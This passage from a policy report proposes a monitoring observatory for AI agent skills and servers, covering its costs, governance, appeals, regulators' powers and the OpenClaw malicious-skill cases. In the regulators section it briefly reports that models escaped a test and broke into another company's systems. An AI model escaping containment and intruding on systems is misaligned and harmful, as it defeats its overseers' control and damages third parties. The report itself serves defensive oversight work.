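Computing is a small part of the cost. Holzbauer and colleagues measured the cost of having a language model compare a skill with its repository. On average, a check used 6,725 tokens of input at $1.25 per million and 125 tokens of output at $10 per million, which comes to about $0.0097. Reusing the parts of the prompt that stay the same (caching) reduced this to $0.0021. For all 238,180 skills in their collection:

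238,180 × $0.0097 ≈ $2,310

238,180 × $0.0021 ≈ $500

Rechecking every skill would cost about $120,000 a year if done weekly and $843,000 if done daily. An observatory could avoid most of that cost by checking only skills whose hash had changed. If 5% changed each week, weekly checks would cost about $6,000 a year. These estimates are based on only 20 skills, and the model read just part of each repository, so a thorough check would cost more. At 55 cents a skill, the highest price in the tests by Yang and colleagues, one pass over every skill would cost $131,000.

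People cost far more. If two people independently review each of 2,000 sampled skills, and each spends half an hour per skill, the review takes 2,000 hours. Repeating it every quarter takes 8,000 hours a year, or five people working 1,600 hours each.

Shadowserver gives a rough idea of what each person would cost. It had about 30 staff, according to Help Net Security's *How the Shadowserver Foundation helps network defenders with free intelligence feeds*. Dividing $4.8 million by 30 gives $160,000 per person, including a share of its data centre. The staff numbers below, apart from the five reviewers, are guesses for a small observatory:

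| Work | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly model checks of every skill | 0 | $120,000 |
| Human review | 5 | $800,000 |
| Crawlers, archive and public log | 4 | $640,000 |
| Law, privacy and appeals | 3 | $480,000 |
| Analysis, publishing and management | 3 | $480,000 |
| Total | 15 | $2,520,000 |

Even with no caching and a full check every week, the model accounts for less than 5% of the total cost. A funder could save $400,000 by halving the number of human reviews, but the estimates of harm would be less precise. The budget has no allowance for a lawsuit, which could be expensive for a body that publicly calls other people's software malicious.

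To avoid a funding scare like the CVE programme's, an observatory could take no more than a quarter of its income from any one source and keep a year's spending in reserve. If it lost a funder that provided a quarter of its budget, the reserve would cover the gap for four years. Governments could commit money for five years at a time, and companies could pay into a common fund that an independent board controls.

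### One operator or several?

A single operator would be simpler. An investigator looking into a campaign like Paperclip needs the dates of listing, the evidence of harm and the number of affected machines, and would lose time collecting them from three organisations. Separate operators may also label the same thing differently. After the CVE scare, ENISA launched its own vulnerability identifiers and Luxembourg's response centre started a decentralised system, which The Stack described as one of several emerging alternatives. These systems reduce dependence on one contract, but the same flaw may now have several identifiers.

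Agent components have less of this problem, because a hash is the same no matter who computes it, so organisations can study a skill separately and still match their records. The stronger reason to divide the work is that nobody should have to trust one body with all of it. The public log needs to be open to everyone, while usage records need strict protection, and an organisation suited to one job may be a poor choice for the other.

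| Job | Best operator | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting common record formats | Agentic AI Foundation | Registries and researchers |
| Keeping snapshots and the public log | Non-profit | A university in another country with a full copy |
| Finding suspicious components | Security firms, universities, anyone else | The non-profit's reviewers |
| Estimating how common harm is | Non-profit | Universities, using the archived files |
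| Holding confidential use and incident data | Public authority in each jurisdiction | Courts and privacy regulators |

Like the certificate logs, the component log would let independent monitors look for problems its operator had missed. The authority would give the non-profit only totals or answers to specific questions, such as how many organisations had loaded a component with a given hash.

Dividing the work doesn't help if every part depends on the same funder. Hundreds of organisations assign CVE numbers, but all of them relied on a central service that was funded through a single contract. The non-profit and the university that holds the second copy should therefore have different funders, and each should be able to take over the log if the other closes.

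### Appeals by publishers

A wrong label can ruin a small publisher, and scanners produce many wrong labels. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 268 of the 528 Skills.sh repositories with more than 1,000 stars contained at least one flagged skill. An observatory that published every flag would attach a warning to about half of these popular repositories.

It would also create a lot of work for itself. The scanners had flagged 12,004 skills on Skills.sh. If publishers appealed 5% of those flags and each appeal took two hours, the staff would need about 1,200 hours to hear them. Publishing only the cases that human reviewers had confirmed would prevent most of these appeals.

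Some publishers would still have good reason to appeal. In the official MCP registry, they can do so by opening a GitHub issue that names the server and explains why its removal was wrong, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*. The process is easy to use, but the policy sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't say who will decide.

An observatory should do more, because hosts and registries might block a component everywhere based on the observatory's label. For example, before calling the ClawCall skill malicious for sending out an access key, the observatory should send the publisher the evidence and the hash of the version in question, and allow perhaps five working days for a reply. The publisher could then explain that ClawCall had issued the key itself. If a component were actively stealing passwords, the observatory would have to warn users first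 and hear from the publisher afterwards.

Someone who had no part in the original decision should hear the appeal, and a panel outside the observatory should make the final decision. If the publisher wins, the observatory must send the correction to everyone who received the label. It should also publish how many labels it has withdrawn and how long the appeals took.

A public log makes corrections harder, because a false accusation would stay in it. Many publishers are hobbyists who use their own names, and Article 16 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. The log should therefore hold only hashes of verdicts, as it does for components' files. Staff can then correct the text and the publisher's name in the archive, and a new log entry can show that the observatory has withdrawn the verdict.

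### Including Chinese registries

Chinese registries supplied about half of the records in the census by Tang and colleagues. Outsiders can copy many of these registries' public listings, but records of use and harm are much harder to get.

Downloads are one example. Chinese developers often install Python packages from domestic mirrors, such as Tsinghua University's, and the PyPI counts that Stein used leave those downloads out. An observatory would need counts from the mirrors' operators to measure China's share of global use.

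Chinese law also restricts what companies can share. Rules on software vulnerabilities that took effect in 2021 forbid giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The Data Security Law of the same year requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. A Chinese registry may therefore be unable to send details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign observatory, and would have particular reason to be wary of one run by a foreign government.

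The Agentic AI Foundation is one place to start. Huawei and Lenovo joined it in February 2026, and Ant Group, a large Chinese payments company, joined later that year. These companies could help agree on a common format for public records. A Chinese university could then take its own snapshots in that format and publish the hashes, and researchers elsewhere could compare them with their own. None of this would require sending confidential data abroad.

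An observatory could also follow Shadowserver's example and send every registry a free daily list of confirmed malicious components among its listings, in Chinese where necessary, before asking for anything. If a registry removed them, the next snapshot would show the removal, even if the operator never replied. Until Chinese registries share more, the observatory should publish its counts of listings with and without those registries, and shouldn't call a figure for installs or victims global if it has no data from China.

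## Turning findings into decisions

An observatory can't delete a skill or disable a server itself, so it has to persuade someone who can. How quickly they respond depends on whom it tells and what evidence it sends.

### From flag to follow-up

Imagine that a scanner flags a new version of the calendar server, which adds an outside address to every invitation. The observatory could respond in six steps:

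1. Confirm the harm. Two reviewers read the changed code and run it in a sandbox with an invented calendar. They record the hash of each harmful version and search the archive for copies under other names.
2. Estimate exposure. Hosts search their records for those hashes and report how many organisations have loaded them.
3. Tell those who can act. Hosts come first because they can stop the server from running. The registry, the package index and Google, whose calendars contain the extra guest, should hear the same day.
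4. Decide what to publish, and when.
5. Act. Each recipient checks the evidence and makes its own decision, since the observatory could be wrong. Users also have to remove the extra guest from existing invitations, because disabling the server won't do that.
6. Check the effect. After a day, a week and a month, the observatory looks for surviving listings and asks hosts how many machines still load the harmful version.

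If a component is stealing passwords, the third step should come before the second, because hosts don't need to know the number of victims to start blocking it.

The warning also has to explain what users should do after removing the component. For example, OSV's *MAL-2026-3847* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws and malicious packages, covers a package that a password-stealing worm had infected. The entry advises users to replace every key stored on the affected computer, using a different one, and warns that removing the package may leave other malicious software behind.

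### Who can do what

| Who | What they can do | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Delist the component, close the publisher's account | Installed copies, listings elsewhere |
| Package index | Remove a version or the whole package | Installed copies, caches, company mirrors |
| Host maker | Warn users, block new installations, disable installed copies | Hosts that don't update, data already stolen |
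| Lab | Withdraw a connector, change what its agent may do without asking | Other labs' agents |
| Employer | Remove the component from staff computers, replace passwords | Everyone else's computers |
| Regulator | Ask, warn, order a company to act, write a rule | Anything outside its legal powers |

A change to an agent's default permissions affects every component at once, so it suits tools that are powerful rather than malicious. If many calendar servers can invite strangers, a lab could have its agent ask for the user's approval before contacting anyone outside their organisation. The lab should reserve these requests for risky actions, because people who see too many will approve them without reading.

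Delisting a component does not uninstall it, and there seems to be no public figure for how long agents keep using installed copies. The closest evidence is that the security company Kaspersky's products were still detecting malicious OpenClaw skill activity in the first half of June 2026, months after ClawHub introduced its new checks. But new skills, not just old copies, could have caused these detections, and Kaspersky sells protection against both.

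A simple calculation shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose that 1,000 machines load a malicious skill on the day a registry deletes it, and 400 still load it 30 days later. If machines drop the skill at a steady rate, half of them will have done so after about 23 days. The total exposure after deletion, counting one machine with the skill for one day as one machine-day, is:

1,000 × 30 ÷ ln(1,000 ÷ 400) ≈ 32,700 machine-days

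If hosts disabled the skill everywhere after two days, the total would be about 1,900. If their block reached only 80% of machines, it would be:

1,900 + 20% × (32,700 − 1,900) ≈ 8,100 machine-days

Even this incomplete block would prevent three quarters of the exposure that remains after delisting. The starting numbers are invented, but hosts could replace them with real ones from the records they need for the sixth step.

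### What regulators can order in December 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August. Its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these aren't enough, the office can demand information or access to a model, require the company to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

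These powers apply to the companies that make models, so they reach components only indirectly. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), national authorities supervise most other AI systems. Still, the AI Office could ask a lab how its model handles malicious instructions in a skill. Dutch ministers told the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, that a model's ability to interact with other software could create systemic risks. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce such risks.

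The Commission's powers are also slow to use. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported similar incidents. The Commission sent both labs questions in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing the answers and might open formal investigations that month or in January. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because it exempts research. The malicious Paperclip skills spread on Skills.sh for only three weeks, so a procedure like this would have started long after the damage.

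An observatory would be more useful to the AI Office as a source of evidence about lasting weaknesses, such as a host that repeatedly fails to disable malicious skills. The office may need the help. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

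The Cyber Resilience Act will give national authorities more direct powers over components when it applies in full, on 11 December 2027 according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an authority that has "sufficient reason" to suspect a significant cybersecurity risk must evaluate the product. If the product breaks the rules, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it.

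Three other parts of the Act would suit an observatory's findings:

- Article 57 lets authorities act against a product that follows the rules but still threatens, for example, people's safety or an essential service. This could apply to a powerful server with no flaw in its code.
- Article 60 requires authorities to carry out "sweeps", in which several countries check the same kind of product at once, sometimes buying it under a false identity. An observatory could suggest which kinds of server to check.
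- Article 52 tells authorities to help research organisations cooperate with them, which gives an observatory a route for sending evidence.

None of this will help much with skills that hobbyists publish for free, because the Act mostly leaves them out.

UK financial supervisors can impose rules on companies that banks depend on. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began overseeing four "critical third parties" on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. They are companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* explains that these companies must follow rules on resilience and submit a self-assessment every year.

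The Treasury decides which companies to add to the UK's Critical Third Parties regime. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee thinks the regime may eventually need to include specific AI firms. If an observatory found that many banks' agents relied on the same payment server, the Treasury would have a concrete reason to consider adding the server's operator. Supervisors can already question the banks, so they wouldn't have to wait for that decision. They could also alert their European counterparts through the information-sharing agreement described in RegTech Analyst's *UK and EU regulators align on critical third-party oversight*.

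In the United States, AI companies' safety commitments to the federal government are voluntary, and Congress has given no agency the kind of powers over models that the Commission has. Officials can warn the public and ask companies to act. Under older powers, CISA can order civilian federal agencies to remove software from their own systems, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. For a malicious skill on private computers, though, calling the company that makes the host would probably achieve more than either power.

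### How authorities responded to OpenClaw

Several authorities have already had to respond to harmful components without an observatory's help. On 2 February 2026, VirusTotal reported in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that it had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills over the previous few days. Two days later, ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, published *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), which passed on researchers' findings about more than 230 such skills.

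The Dutch data protection authority issued its own warning on 12 February against using OpenClaw and similar experimental agents on systems that hold sensitive data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI*, the authority also reminded organisations of its powers under the GDPR, which include stopping an organisation from processing personal data, inspecting its premises without notice and fining it. So the authority could already act against a company that used a dangerous skill carelessly, even though it had no obvious power over the skill's publisher.

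China's response went further. In March, its national cyber emergency centre told users to check plugin sources strictly, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). The industry ministry's vulnerability database added a list of "six dos and six don'ts", which included limiting OpenClaw's exposure to the internet and giving it as few privileges as possible, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). ForkLog, citing Bloomberg, reported that state bodies had orders not to install OpenClaw on work devices. On 22 April, 79 days after VirusTotal's report, China's virus emergency centre warned specifically about malicious skill packages, according to MLex's *China flags 'OpenClaw' skill packages over malware risk* (2026).

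The Dutch authority warned about a whole class of agents rather than specific skills. This may well have been the right advice, since the authority also doubted that such tools met basic security requirements. But it couldn't determine from public data how many Dutch organisations had loaded a malicious skill. If only a few had, it could have contacted them directly. The available figures measured other things, such as the share of analysed skills that were malicious, which the security company Bitdefender put at about 17%, according to Unit 42.

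### When to publish

Publishing a list of malicious components early can stop people from installing them that day, but it also shows attackers which versions to alter or abandon.

How long the observatory should wait before publishing a finding depends on what it has found. The publisher of a malicious component already knows how the attack works, so the observatory can publish once the main hosts have had a few hours to block it. With a vulnerable component, other people could use the details to attack it, so the publisher should get time to repair it first. Security researchers often allow 90 days, and less if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The EU also allows for delay, and in December 2025 the Commission adopted rules on when national response teams may hold back reports they receive under the Cyber Resilience Act. Components that are merely powerful don't belong on a public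 warning list, though the observatory can include them in its statistics.

The observatory can estimate how many more people a malicious skill would reach if it delayed publishing a finding. If a skill gains 50 users a day, waiting a week for the publisher's reply adds 350. When reviewers are 95% sure that the skill is malicious, the delay exposes about 333 people on average, while publishing immediately carries a 5% risk of accusing an honest publisher. If the only evidence is a scanner's flag with a 7% chance of being right, the delay exposes about 25 people on average, and publishing immediately would probably harm an honest publisher.

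Hosts can make this choice easier by pausing new installations for a day or two while reviewers finish. They can reverse a pause if the flag turns out to be wrong, but a publisher may never fully recover from a public accusation. Secret pauses would be open to abuse, so the host should tell the publisher immediately, and the public log should show every pause within, say, 30 days.

### Does the observatory earn its keep?

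A funder needs to know whether the observatory finds threats earlier than anyone else. Lead time measures this as the number of days between the observatory's warning and the first public warning from another source, and it has to account for late and missed warnings too. Suppose five malicious skills were discovered in a year. The observatory was 12 days early on one, 3 days early on another, 1 day late on a third and 6 days late on a fourth, and it missed the fifth. The median for all five is one day late, although the observatory could advertise an average lead of 7.5 days by counting only its two successes.

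The share of alerts that were right also matters, and someone other than the original reviewers should judge whether each one was. A registry's decision to remove a component isn't enough to prove that the alert about it was right. If 38 of 40 alerts were right, the success rate would be 95%, but with so few alerts the true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

To measure its coverage and see where to improve, the observatory should start from harmful components that others have confirmed. Suppose security firms confirmed 50, and the observatory had copies of 45 but had warned about only 20. Better crawling could have found the 5 it lacked, but its scanners or reviewers had missed 25 that were already in its archive.

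All this could go well without affecting anyone's decisions, so the observatory should also count the decisions its findings changed, including decisions to do less. For example, a supervisor might plan to question 300 banks about a flawed payment server, learn that only four use it, and write to those four. If the observatory changed five decisions in a year, at an estimated annual cost of $2.5 million, each would cost about $500,000, and a funder could judge whether they were worth it.

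### Would regulators have acted anyway?

A sceptic could argue that regulators don't need this monitoring, and the OpenClaw case is good evidence for that view. Security firms found the malicious skills and published their findings for free. Thailand's response team reacted within two days and the Dutch authority within ten. The registry also changed its practices. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Skills Turn OpenClaw Into Malware Delivery Platform* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes new automated scans to the firms' discoveries. The Bank of England's plans for agents that make payments also seem to rest mainly on surveys and conversations with firms, although the Bank had access to Stein's monitor.

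OpenClaw was one of the most talked-about agents in the world, so security firms had good reason to study it. Less famous components may not get that attention. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment in June, so there was little public feedback to alert anyone to a problem. Many of those skills may have few users, though, in which case missing them would do little harm. The OpenClaw warnings also don't show whether regulators chose well, because there was no public count of affected machines before or after any of them.

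The observatory can show sceptics whether its findings influence decisions only if it keeps records from the start. Before officials receive a finding, they should write down what they intend to do and what evidence they already have. They should do this beforehand because people tend to exaggerate or forget how much a report influenced them. Afterwards, they should record what they did and whether another source gave them the same information in time to act on it. An outside auditor could read the confidential entries and publish the totals.

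The observatory could also test some effects by experiment. Suppose it finds 200 publishers whose servers have a minor flaw that nobody is exploiting. It could notify 100 of them, chosen at random, immediately and the rest four weeks later. If 45 of the first group and 15 of the second had repaired their servers just before the second round of notices, the early notices would have produced about 30 extra repairs. Delaying warnings about active theft would be wrong, so assessing their effects would still depend on the officials' written records. If three years of records contained no decision that the alerts had changed, the funder should stop paying for them and keep only the archive, which researchers could still use.
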